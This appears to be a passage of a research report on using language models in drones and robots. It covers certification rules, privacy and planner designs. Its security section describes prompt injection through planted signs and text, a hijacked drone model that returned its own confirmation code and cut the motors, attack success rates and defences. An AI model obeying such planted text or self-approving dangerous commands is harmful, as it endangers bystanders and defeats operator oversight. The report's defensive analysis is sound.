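| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few people badly hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin that the crew can easily handle | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
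| E | No safety effect | None | No limit | 0 |

The failure rates apply to an overall failure, such as losing all pitch control, not to the software itself. Engineers can calculate these rates for parts that wear out or break at random. But software fails because someone made a mistake in it, and nobody can test it for billions of hours to measure how often it fails. The assurance level therefore sets how thoroughly the developers must look for mistakes.

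The biggest step is between levels D and C. At level D, developers test the software against its requirements but don't have to measure coverage, which is how much of the code their tests reach. That requirement starts at level C and gets stricter at B and A. Coverage proves little for a neural network, so level D is the highest level at which a developer can follow the conventional process without having to rely on it. This is probably one reason regulators have started there.

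### Three functions of one drone

Suppose a 15-kilogram drone inspects roofs in a suburb. It carries nobody, so the assessment covers people on the ground and in other aircraft.

If attitude control fails, the drone falls and could kill someone. That puts the function at the top of the scale, although the exact letter depends on the drone's size and how many people are below.

The post-flight report is normally level E, because the drone has already landed. But if a technician uses the report to decide whether to replace a motor, a missing line could cause the drone to crash on its next flight. EASA (2026) makes a similar distinction in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. An AI tool may need no separate approval if someone independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without that check, the evidence for the tool has to match the risk.

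The level for route suggestion depends on how the routes are used, even when the model is the same. If a pilot checks every route on a map before takeoff, a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes and level D is plausible. If the drone flies the route unchecked, the same mistake could send it through the approach path to a hospital helipad, and the function moves to C or higher. An assessor would also want to know whether the pilot actually checks the routes, and EASA warns in the same paper that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

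### A standard seven years in the making

DO-178C was written for code that people write. A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first issue will cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. It will apply only up to level C, so developers can't use it for a system whose hazard assessment requires level A or B.

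In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish the document in June 2026 and were still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The web page for EUROCAE's WG-114 committee now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. It had not appeared by early December. Reports on example applications and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, are due in June 2027.

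The first issue of the standard, which has not yet been published, will be a poor fit for language models. Developers now usually train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. The training data is also usually held by the vendor.

Publication won't make the standard law either. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on chips for machine learning, predicts that regulators will recognise it as a means of compliance, so a company could show that it meets the rules by following the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues compared the positions of EASA and the FAA and found that both had reservations. EASA worried the standard would come too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA thought it put too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model.

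The FAA wants developers to measure, among other things, how far a model's output is from the expected output and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Neither measurement is easy to apply to a spoken order, because there is often no single correct response and one added word can reverse the order's meaning.

There is no agreement yet on levels A and B. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that no single method is sufficient at every level. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictive system designs each met only some of the certification objectives.

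### EASA's limit for language models

Only one regulator's guidance deals with language models directly. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI in June and took comments until 12 August. As Ramos Silva and Burke summarise it, the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component because the user has no control over its design. It limits such a model to level D or lower and does not allow it to contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation.

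The second limit, on hazards, is needed because aviation engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level than its function if an independent component would contain its failures. A developer might therefore argue that a model behind a good monitor needs only level D, even in a function that could hurt someone. The second limit appears to rule that out. On the inspection drone, the model could write the report and suggest routes for a pilot to check, but it could not control attitude.

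How strictly EASA would read "contribute" is an open question if something else would stop every dangerous command the model could send.

According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also let an EASA board lower the required level by one step for an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall. The reduction would never apply to catastrophic failures. Conventional certification considers only what happens when a system fails, so an obstacle detector that prevents ten collisions and causes one gets no credit for the ten.

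The concept paper isn't binding. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published in November 2025, is closer to law. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that generative AI will be covered later, and that EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

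DroneServer would fall outside this proposal for two reasons. It uses generative AI, and Ramos Silva and Burke think it most likely belongs in EASA's category for advanced automation, where the system acts and a person supervises from a distance.

Until general rules exist, regulators handle learned components one project at a time. They can write a special condition, which is an extra set of requirements for a design that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* describes the agency's first two concept papers as already in use this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no learned components at levels A or B.

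### The Collins cruise-altitude adviser

The FAA has instead started with real products and left general standards for later. Its 2024 roadmap, which sets out a strategy rather than detailed rules, recommends keeping existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate. It also recommends approving fixed models before ones that keep learning, and beginning with functions such as level D advisers.

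The cruise-altitude network from Collins Aerospace is a worked example of the certification process. Collins chose the function because little could go wrong. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, an engineer at the company: "It wasn't a new capability; the goal was to test the certification path itself."

The hazard assessment came first and assigned the advisory function to level D. Collins then described the network and its test results to the FAA in a white paper. The two sides agreed on what evidence would count and recorded this in an issue paper, the FAA's usual way of settling a question that its rules don't answer. Collins still had to meet the normal requirements for level D. The work with the FAA took more than a year.

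A language model that suggests drone routes would also be advisory, and a careful assessor might put it at level D. But it would lack most of what made the Collins case manageable. Collins's network has few inputs, the company controlled its training data, and an older algorithm already did the same job. Ford also stresses that the finished network is frozen and always gives the same output for the same input, which nobody can promise for a hosted language model.

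### Why small drones face fewer limits

Assurance levels come from aircraft type certification, which many small drones never go through. In Europe, a drone under 25 kilograms can fly low-risk missions within the pilot's sight without authorisation. In the United States, most commercial drones of that size need no airworthiness certificate.

For riskier flights, European operators usually carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which looks at the operation as a whole. The operator works out the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, then the air risk from the traffic in that airspace. Together these give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. The same drone can be at level II over farmland and level IV over a town.

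Higher levels require more evidence. At SAIL I and II, operators don't have to show that the drone's design meets a system-safety standard. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* (2025), a declaration is enough at SAIL III, but at SAIL IV the designer needs a design verification report. At the top two levels, the drone needs certification much like any other aircraft.

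SORA's target rates are also far easier to test. They allow a loss of control roughly once in 100 flight hours at SAIL II and once in 1,000 at SAIL III. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 hours without a loss of control would support the SAIL III rate, as long as the software stays the same and the test flights resemble later flights. Thirty drones could complete those hours by flying 100 hours each.

The limits in EASA's concept paper therefore don't stop a developer from letting a language model send waypoints to a small drone over a field, though the operator remains responsible for the flight. But for SORA operations at SAIL III, EASA's means of compliance excludes AI technologies, which "will require particular compliance demonstration". An operator who relies on a language model for safety at that level has to propose the evidence and persuade the authority to accept it.

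Certification rules probably explain some of the difference between what developers say about language models and what they build. Most of the projects that Chen and colleagues found on GitHub would never have needed a certificate, so certification can't have kept those developers from giving the model more control. But it may be the main obstacle for a company that wants to fly drones over a city.

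### Ground robots and road vehicles

No equivalent of the A-to-E scale covers all ground robots. Carmakers have their own safety standards, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends them to AI in road vehicles, including training data and the argument that a learned component is safe enough. For other machines, ISO is drafting ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI systems. ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications, points out that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would matter to engineers who use a language model to write control code. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

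European law is stricter for robots than for small drones in one respect. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The control system must also keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, much as a geofence does for a drone. The wording leaves room for a robot maker to argue that a model whose weights are frozen no longer evolves. A language model that only reports what the robot did would not be a safety component.

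The AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The duties don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Regulators have to work them into their own rules, which is the purpose of EASA's notice of November 2025.

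Few of these texts bind anyone yet:

| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DO-178C | Voluntary, but the normal way to get airborne software approved |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Unpublished draft |
| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance, not binding |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal for future rules |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, not binding |
| Special conditions and issue papers | Apply to particular projects or products |
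| EU drone rules | Binding, with SORA as an accepted way to assess risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 22440 | Draft |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act | In force, with the high-risk duties postponed |

Almost none of these rules apply to military systems. The AI Act exempts them, and EASA certifies civil aircraft, so the dispute over language models in weapons has to be settled through defence policy and contracts.

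### Whether the rules are too slow

The committee behind ED-324 started work a year before OpenAI released GPT-3. If the standard's first issue appears on time, it will have taken seven years, and it still won't properly cover the kind of model developers now want to use. Collins needed more than a year to agree on the evidence for one small network, and a language-model vendor may release several new versions in that time.

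On the panel that Evans reports, Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, argued that certification "can't keep pace with technology" as long as it depends on purely physical tests, and that the delay holds back systems before they can prove their safety benefits. He wants regulators to accept more evidence from simulation. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation would like a way to update trained models periodically without recertifying them from scratch.

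If a learned obstacle detector would prevent collisions, each year of delay allows some that could have been avoided. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods can't. It argues for going slowly because the amount of evidence should match the risk, and because introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Starting with advisory systems lets regulators find out which evidence is useful while mistakes still do little harm. Wes Ryan, the panel's moderator, who spent 20 years at the FAA, said the agency has a similar aim and wants industry "to help teach the regulator".

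The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks even this goes too far. It says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and it warns against any framework that could be read as giving AI operational authority.

Damush's complaint is strongest for small, fixed networks. Joby uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and engineers can define a correct answer for each. Faster rules could plausibly get such systems into service sooner. But even if a regulator published a standard tomorrow for general-purpose language models in level A functions, no developer could meet it, because the necessary evidence doesn't exist. More simulation wouldn't supply that evidence, since it can't cover orders that nobody thought of.

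The step-by-step approach has a weakness, because a system that nobody may use can't build up a record. EASA's draft includes a partial solution, shadow operations, in which a system runs alongside the real one and collects data without controlling anything. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests gaining early experience with drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. This has already begun for language models, since small drones can fly with them today. Those flights will be useful evidence only if operators record failures as carefully as Ramos Silva and Burke did, which no rule requires for the lowest-risk flights.

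## Hostile inputs and data that leaves the vehicle

Certification rules deal mostly with accidental failures. If a language model mishandles one order in a million, an operator may never give that order, but an attacker who finds it can give it repeatedly. A low average failure rate therefore offers little protection against deliberate attacks.

### Orders and data in the same stream

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, so that the model treats them as orders. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The notice could be genuine, out of date or planted by a thief. The model receives the notice and the operator's order as tokens in the same input, and it may change the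 destination.

Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They carried control tones on the same line as voices, so people could get free calls by whistling the right tone. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the fraud ended after a new standard in the 1980s moved control signals to a separate channel. Programmers can protect databases in a comparable way, by sending the command and the user's text separately so that the database never runs the text as a command.

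Language models do not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He compares the model to a deputy who has authority and can be talked into misusing it by a stranger. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

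Developers can't simply keep outside text away from the model, because reading it is often the reason for using the model. A drone that looks up the nearest hospital has to read the map service's answer.

### Where an attacker can get in

A conventional autopilot accepts a fixed set of messages and sensor readings. A language model adds anything that contains words. What an attacker gains depends on how much authority the model has:

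| Entry point | If the model only advises | If the model commands |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's link | False plans and reports | Every command the model may send |
| Another robot | A false account of what that robot saw | Wrong movements, possibly across a fleet |
| Map service, document or stored note | A wrong place in a suggested route | A flight to the wrong place |
| Sign or screen in the camera image | A misleading description | A new destination or repeated stops |
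| Model supplier | Bad advice in situations the attacker chose | Dangerous commands in those situations |

The middle column is safer only if someone really checks the advice.

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks on robots that use foundation models and on related systems. In these studies, robots picked the wrong object, left their route, froze or drifted slowly off course. Some attacks used false warnings to make a robot stop repeatedly. A delivery drone that keeps stopping to hover will run down its battery.

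Half of the 58 records involve cameras and other sensors. Ten involve readable text in the surroundings, 6 involve networks and cloud services, 4 involve other robots, and 2 involve stored memory or retrieved documents. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure researchers' interest, not danger. They suspect memory will matter more as robots keep notes between missions, because a planted note can affect many later tasks, while a sign has no effect once the robot leaves.

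A model can agree to a harmful request without being able to carry it out, because the robot may lack the skill or the plan may contain a function that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues therefore consider tests that only check for refusal to be a poor measure of physical risk. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem, in which models refuse in words but still produce the commands. It adds that a filter on wording can't determine whether "move forward" is safe where the robot is standing.

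An attacker can sometimes misdirect a robot without planting an instruction, by giving it a false position for an object. The robot can then follow the operator's order faithfully and still do what the attacker wants. Robots without language models have this weakness too, and separating orders from other text doesn't fix it.

### How well current models resist

Model makers have made hidden instructions much less effective. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark with 1,804 attacks on software agents. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. The chance within 15 attempts was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

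Those attacks came from a fixed list. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with an attacking program that improves its attempts, giving it 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacks worked in 9.26% of tries. Anthropic then added probes that inspect incoming content for planted instructions, and the success rate fell to 2.05%. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 31 to 18, and that number matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually get fewer attempts and don't know the system as well. However, someone who paints a sign on a roof gets another attempt every time a drone photographs it.

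Most of what a drone's model reads is outside content, and attacks hidden in such content seem to work better than direct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of attacks that came through tools and other content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Resistance to injection also doesn't help if the attacker takes over the operator's own link, because the orders then arrive through the channel the model is meant to obey. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but in tests of openly malicious requests to software agents it refused less often than any other model tested.

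These figures all come from software agents. Chepuri and Srivastava tested models as robot planners, using planted text meant to change the destination, the object, the permitted area or a limit such as speed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small hosted model, followed the planted text in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, one of the laptop models from the DroneServer study, followed it in 86 of 120. Both are well behind the best current models, but a drone can carry only small models.

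### Taking authority away from the reader

David C advises developers to concentrate on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, because an attacker can endlessly rephrase a planted instruction to get past a filter. He recommends a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from another party, its privileges drop to that party's. For example, a model that has just read a stranger's printed sign shouldn't be allowed to redirect the drone, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

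One way to apply the rule is to use two models. The first reads the outside content but can't operate anything. It passes its findings in a fixed format to the second, which has access to the tools. On a drone, the first model might look at a photograph and fill in three fields: the number of people, the number of vehicles, and whether the ground is level. The text of a sign in the photograph wouldn't reach the second model, because the format has no field for it.

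*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested this idea on a software agent, using 649 attacks that had all worked against an undefended version with a single model. The fixed format alone let through 92 attacks (14.18%), splitting the access to tools let through two (0.31%), and both together stopped all 649. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate for attacks of this kind could still be nearly 0.5%. An attacker who knew about the defence would also design new attacks, which could, for example, make the first model fill in a field wrongly and report that nobody is standing on a crowded lawn.

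A similar separation limits damage in a group of robots. Some systems make one model call for the whole group, so text that one robot sees can influence the orders for all of them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) gave each robot its own call. In five runs with three robots and planted text in front of one of them, the other two carried out none of the attacker's actions. The targeted robot still followed the text at a rate of 0.50. Five runs are very few, but the result is to be expected because the planted text never reached the other robots' models. It could reach them if the robots pass messages to each other.

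### A mission the model can't change

Chepuri and Srivastava's system lets the planner read everything, then checks each action against a mission the operator has signed. To create the mission, the system turns the operator's request into a structured list. A model may draft the list, but a person must confirm it. The list specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, limits such as speed, and an expiry time. The operator's digital signature makes any later change detectable.

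Every value in a proposed action also has a label identifying its source. The policy allows camera data to be used to establish that a door is closed, but it doesn't allow text in a camera image to change the destination. In the hospital example, the planner may propose Station 103, but the gate compares this with Station 101 in the signed mission and rejects it. If the station really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

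A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot acts only if both agree:

execute = authorized(action, mission, state, time) AND safe(action, state)

The first condition blocks dangerous actions that the second allows. Driving to Station 103 breaks no speed limit and hits nobody, so a safety check would allow it. Chepuri and Srivastava wrote eleven such actions, each safe but unauthorized. The safety gate alone let all eleven through, as intended. The two gates together blocked them and still accepted seven legitimate actions.

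In the trials with live models, the planners proposed 109 unauthorized actions in 240 attempts, and the gate refused every one. An action counted as unauthorized if it went outside the signed mission, which is what the gate checks for. The perfect score therefore shows that the code works, but it is little evidence of whether people will write good missions.

In one early run, the gate allowed a return to base that the attacker had prompted. The mission should have permitted a return only when the battery was low, but the policy lacked that condition. With the condition added, the gate blocked the same action.

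An attacker can also do harm within the mission's limits, for example by making the planner propose forbidden actions until the robot runs out of time. If the robot's position estimate is wrong, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room. Chepuri and Srivastava have not yet tested the system in a simulator or with ROS 2, the software that many robots use to connect their components. If the gate itself fails, their design blocks ordinary actions but still allows a few emergency ones, such as halting or returning to a marked safe place.

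### Approval on a separate channel

A signed mission can't anticipate everything, so some actions need a person's approval at the time. This protects the vehicle only if the model can't give that approval itself. DroneServer sent the confirmation code for dangerous commands to the model, and in the injection trials a manipulated model returned the code and cut the motors. Sending the code to the operator's phone instead would have protected the aircraft.

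If the model writes the summary on the operator's approval screen, it can describe a flight to the wrong address as a routine return. The screen should show the actual command, taken directly from the software that will send it, with the coordinates plotted on a map.

Chepuri and Srivastava tie each approval to one action in one version of the mission, so permission to enter one restricted room doesn't cover the others. Riskier actions need more approvers. One operator is enough for an ordinary corridor, a restricted area also needs a supervisor, and disabling a safety device needs a larger group. This keeps requests rare for routine work, which matters because people who have to approve something every minute tend to stop reading the requests.

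Waiting for a person takes seconds or minutes, so approval suits a change of destination much better than a collision in progress.

Several of the entry points have few defences. Of the 61 defence records that Liu and colleagues collected, 46 cover the step where a plan becomes an action, which is also where the monitors described in a later section work. Only five cover text in the robot's surroundings, four cover other robots, and two cover networks and cloud services. A check on the final action catches many attacks regardless of how they began, but it may not detect a planted note in the robot's memory, and a strict check can stop the robot too often.

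### One request to a cloud model

The data in a request can cause harm even if nobody attacks the model. Suppose a roof inspector types "If nobody is on the roof, land on the flat part" and the model runs in the cloud. The program on the ground sends the model a request containing the inspector's words, the list of available functions, the drone's position, height and battery level, and a camera frame. The frame shows the roof, the neighbour's garden and a car's number plate. If the program sends the original image file, the file may also include the time and coordinates.

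The drone sends this data by radio to the ground station, which forwards it over the internet. Encryption protects it on the way, but the vendor's server has to decrypt it to run the model. A reseller or the app's developer may handle it in between. If the model then looks up an address, the map company receives the location too.

The next turn sends more, because the program usually resends the whole conversation, including the first photograph unless the developer removes it. After twenty turns, the vendor has a fairly detailed track of the flight. Some proposed uses would send still more data. For example, *Large Language Model-Assisted UAV Operations and Communications* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using models to interpret network logs and radio conditions.

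The contract determines who may keep the data a vehicle sends out. In 2025, OpenAI's developer terms excluded customer data from training by default but let the company store it for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers with special approval could have OpenAI store nothing. Google's terms for the Gemini developer service let it use content from most free accounts, but not paid ones, to improve its products, and human reviewers could read that content. A hobbyist with a free account may therefore share far more than a company flying the same drone. Vendors change these terms often, so an operator has to check the current version for its product and account.

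A court can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would normally have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order lasted until September and did not affect developers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing.

### When the camera films bystanders

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data. The law exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this exemption narrowly in 2014, ruling that it didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A hobbyist who films a public park can't safely assume that the exemption applies.

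A company needs a legal basis to film bystanders. It must inform them, collect only what it needs and delete the images when it no longer needs them. If a model vendor processes frames on its behalf, the company needs a contract that controls what the vendor does with them. Before it monitors a public place systematically and on a large scale, it must assess the risks in writing. Under EU drone rules, even the operator of a drone under 250 grams must register if the drone carries a camera, unless it counts as a toy.

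The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind, so a company's duties depend on the state and on what it does with the images. Illinois requires written consent before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry. Asking a model whether anyone is on a roof therefore carries less legal risk there than asking it to identify the person.

### Data that crosses borders

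Governments worried about drone data before anyone connected a language model to a drone. In 2017, the US Army ordered its units to stop using drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, citing cyber vulnerabilities. A law passed in December 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones from Chinese companies, with some exceptions. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give companies in China, Russia and four other countries access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. Precise locations from more than 1,000 devices can count as bulk data, and a large robot fleet could reach that number.

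The GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the EU only if it stays protected. In 2023, the European Commission approved transfers to American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To send data to a country without such approval, such as China, a company usually needs contractual safeguards and has to assess whether local law undermines them. China also restricts data exports.

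Manufacturers have responded with limits of their own. DJI introduced a mode that cuts its flight app off from the internet, and in 2024 it stopped letting American users upload their flight records to its servers.

Some robots have sent out data that their users did not expect to share. Researchers led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics reported in 2025 that Unitree's G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that some workers who labelled images to train AI had posted private photographs from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. The testers had agreed to share data, but iRobot had passed the images to the contractor that employed these workers.

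Both cases show that a connected robot can leak data even when no language model needs it, and that a company can keep its promises about data only if its contractors do too. A cloud model adds another recipient, which usually receives the data in a form that is easy to read and search.

### What a local model solves

When the model runs on the vehicle or on the operator's own computer, the vendor doesn't receive the data. It therefore has nothing to store or to hand over to a foreign court, and the operator doesn't need to rely on the vendor's deletion policy. The operator still has duties toward bystanders because it is filming them.

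Running the model locally doesn't keep data on the robot if the robot can send it out another way. A planted instruction could make a local model email its photographs to a stranger if the model has an email function. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks from an agent's stored memory, which can expose logs and user data, among the threats to such robots. A drone that crashes in someone's garden may also have its whole log on board.

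The main drawback of laptop models is their weaker performance. In the DroneServer study, they failed most of their missions, and Qwen2.5 7B followed planted text far more often than the hosted Claude model did. A developer who switches to a laptop model to protect bystanders' privacy may make the drone easier to hijack, which would make the signed mission and the separate approval even more important. A downloaded model can also contain a hidden flaw that someone planted during training. Liu and colleagues note that attackers design such flaws to leave ordinary test results unchanged.

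A nearby workstation can run a more capable model than the drone can, and the data still stays with the operator. If the model runs in the cloud, a small program on the drone can reduce what is sent by blurring faces and number plates first, or by sending only a short description such as "two people, one car, level ground". This works if the task doesn't depend on the removed details and the program finds every face.

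Privacy is therefore a reason to care about where a model runs, but it has no bearing on whether the model should control the vehicle. An onboard model that steers the drone may send nothing to anyone, while a cloud model that only gives advice may receive the same frames and positions as one that gives commands. It may even receive more, since writing an inspection report might require every photograph from the flight, including those of the neighbour's garden, while picking the next waypoint might require only coordinates.

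## Language models as planners with a fixed set of commands

The commands a model may issue matter more for safety than where the model runs. Developers usually limit its authority by giving it a fixed list of commands that it can only arrange into a plan. Ordinary software then checks the plan, works out the details and passes it to the autopilot.

### Inspecting the north fence

Suppose a farmer says, "Inspect the north fence and come back." Speech-recognition software turns this into text. A program adds the list of allowed commands and the names of places on the farm's map, and sends everything to the model, which returns a plan:

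```
{"steps": [
  {"command": "takeoff", "height_m": 15},
  {"command": "fly_to", "place": "north_fence_west_end", "speed_m_s": 8},
  {"command": "follow_line", "line": "north_fence", "speed_m_s": 2, "camera": "on"},
  {"command": "return_and_land", "speed_m_s": 8}
]}
```

The format is JSON, a common way to write labelled data for programs to read. The model refers to places by name and the map supplies the coordinates, so the model can't get a digit of the longitude wrong.

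The program now runs three deterministic checks. The plan passes the first because every command is on the list and has the right arguments. It also passes the geofence check. The fence is 1,200 metres long and its west end is 200 metres north of the launch point, so the drone never gets more than about 1,217 metres away, which is within the geofence's 1,500-metre limit.

The battery check fails. Allowing a minute for takeoff and landing, the flight takes

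60 + 200/8 + 1,200/2 + 1,217/8 ≈ 837 seconds

or about 14 minutes. The battery lasts 15 minutes, but the rule keeps three in reserve, which leaves 12.

The program could return this error to the model to get a new plan, but in this case it can fix the plan itself by raising the inspection speed to 3 metres per second, the fastest speed at which the camera still takes sharp pictures. This shortens the flight to less than 11 minutes. The program then converts the steps into waypoints and uploads them, and the autopilot flies the mission without the model.

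### How much the model may choose

Real systems differ in how much of this they leave to the model. In *LLM-Land* (Cai, Wu and Zhou, 2025), a predecessor of the onboard landing system in the section on response times, the model supplies only two values: whether an object can move and how high the drone must stay above it. Image software describes the camera view in a short caption, and the language model looks up the object in a small knowledge base before reporting these values. A model predictive controller uses both values as it repeatedly calculates the best path over the next short stretch of flight.

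Its results in simulated landings were similar to the later system's. The model's advice made the controller far less successful without the knowledge base and far more successful with it. A model can therefore make a good controller much worse by giving it bad advice, even if the model never chooses the path.

Even with the knowledge base, the drone landed successfully 60% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama and 94% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter version. Cai, Wu and Zhou attribute the difference to the larger model's slower answers, but a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than a smaller, faster one, so speed can't be the whole explanation. In a real indoor test, with the model running on a laptop on the ground, the drone flew over a seated mannequin and landed safely.

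*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the model a similarly narrow job in planning flights for aircraft as large as a 510-kilogram cargo drone. If the pilot asks to "check all forests near Purdue University within 5 km", the model fills in a form with the starting point, the target, the range in metres and the number of drones, which defaults to one. Conventional algorithms then choose the stops, find a path around restricted airspace and add the takeoff and landing patterns. The pilot can correct the result after every stage.

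Yuan and colleagues place this at the bottom of a five-level ladder:

| Level | What the model produces | What remains for others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parser | Start, destination and places of interest | Route, path, flight patterns, safety pilot |
| 2. Route planner | The sequence of stops | Path, flight patterns, safety pilot |
| 3. Path planner | Waypoints, including heights | Flight patterns, safety pilot |
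| 4. Executor | The full trajectory, including takeoff and landing | Safety pilot |
| 5. Autopilot | Decisions throughout the flight | Help when the model asks for it |

Even at the top level, the model would act through other software rather than move the control surfaces itself, so the level's name is misleading. Yuan and colleagues think current general-purpose models aren't good enough for levels 2 to 5. DroneServer's models already worked at about level 4, though with small drones and simple missions.

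The level 1 system produced an acceptable plan for 97.4% of 1,000 random pairs of airports in Indiana and 97.7% of 1,000 pairs across the United States. All 49 failures came from the conventional path planner, mostly because it routed the aircraft through restricted airspace. It flags such plans before takeoff. These figures cover only plans and don't measure actual flights or whether the model understood the pilot.

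A model can also choose one manoeuvre at a time from a small library that engineers have already tested. After each manoeuvre, it receives the new positions of the drone and nearby objects and chooses again. This lets it correct small errors, such as stopping slightly short of a target, but each manoeuvre has to wait for another answer from the model. The drone also needs a capable controller to carry out the manoeuvres. In one simulation, the model correctly reported an obstacle, but the drone still touched it with the predictive controller switched off.

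*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) has the model write the whole mission at once, as a list of commands with fixed argument types, much like the fence plan. A program carries out the list and calls the model again only if a command fails. Separate software checks every movement, rejecting commands that would cross the geofence and changing a forbidden height to the nearest allowed one. Changing the height keeps the drone safe, but the operator may get a different flight from the one they asked for.

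Uysal and colleagues tried 108 requests in simulation and described the results without giving success rates. Requests with explicit numbers, such as "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3", worked most reliably. Searches for objects failed when the vision software didn't recognise the object. In missions with several steps, an unnoticed early error could ruin the rest.

The best evidence from real aircraft comes from *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, 2026), which used GPT-4o to coordinate three aircraft, each with a safety pilot. The model converts the order "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue" into two function calls, one that recalls the yellow aircraft and one that gives its waypoints to the blue one. If an order is unclear, the model can return a question instead of a command.

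Two of the four test flights mostly worked, but one aircraft missed its last waypoint in the wind and never triggered its return, so a pilot had to take over. In the other two flights, the model refused to take control after takeoff because it judged that the safety conditions weren't met. An inconsistent altitude reading may have caused the refusals. They were safe because human pilots were already flying the aircraft.

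### What a short list gives up

Ten commands can form 100 two-command sequences, and testers can try them all. DroneServer's 98 functions can form 9,604. Arguments such as height and speed add many more cases, but engineers can test each argument at its limits.

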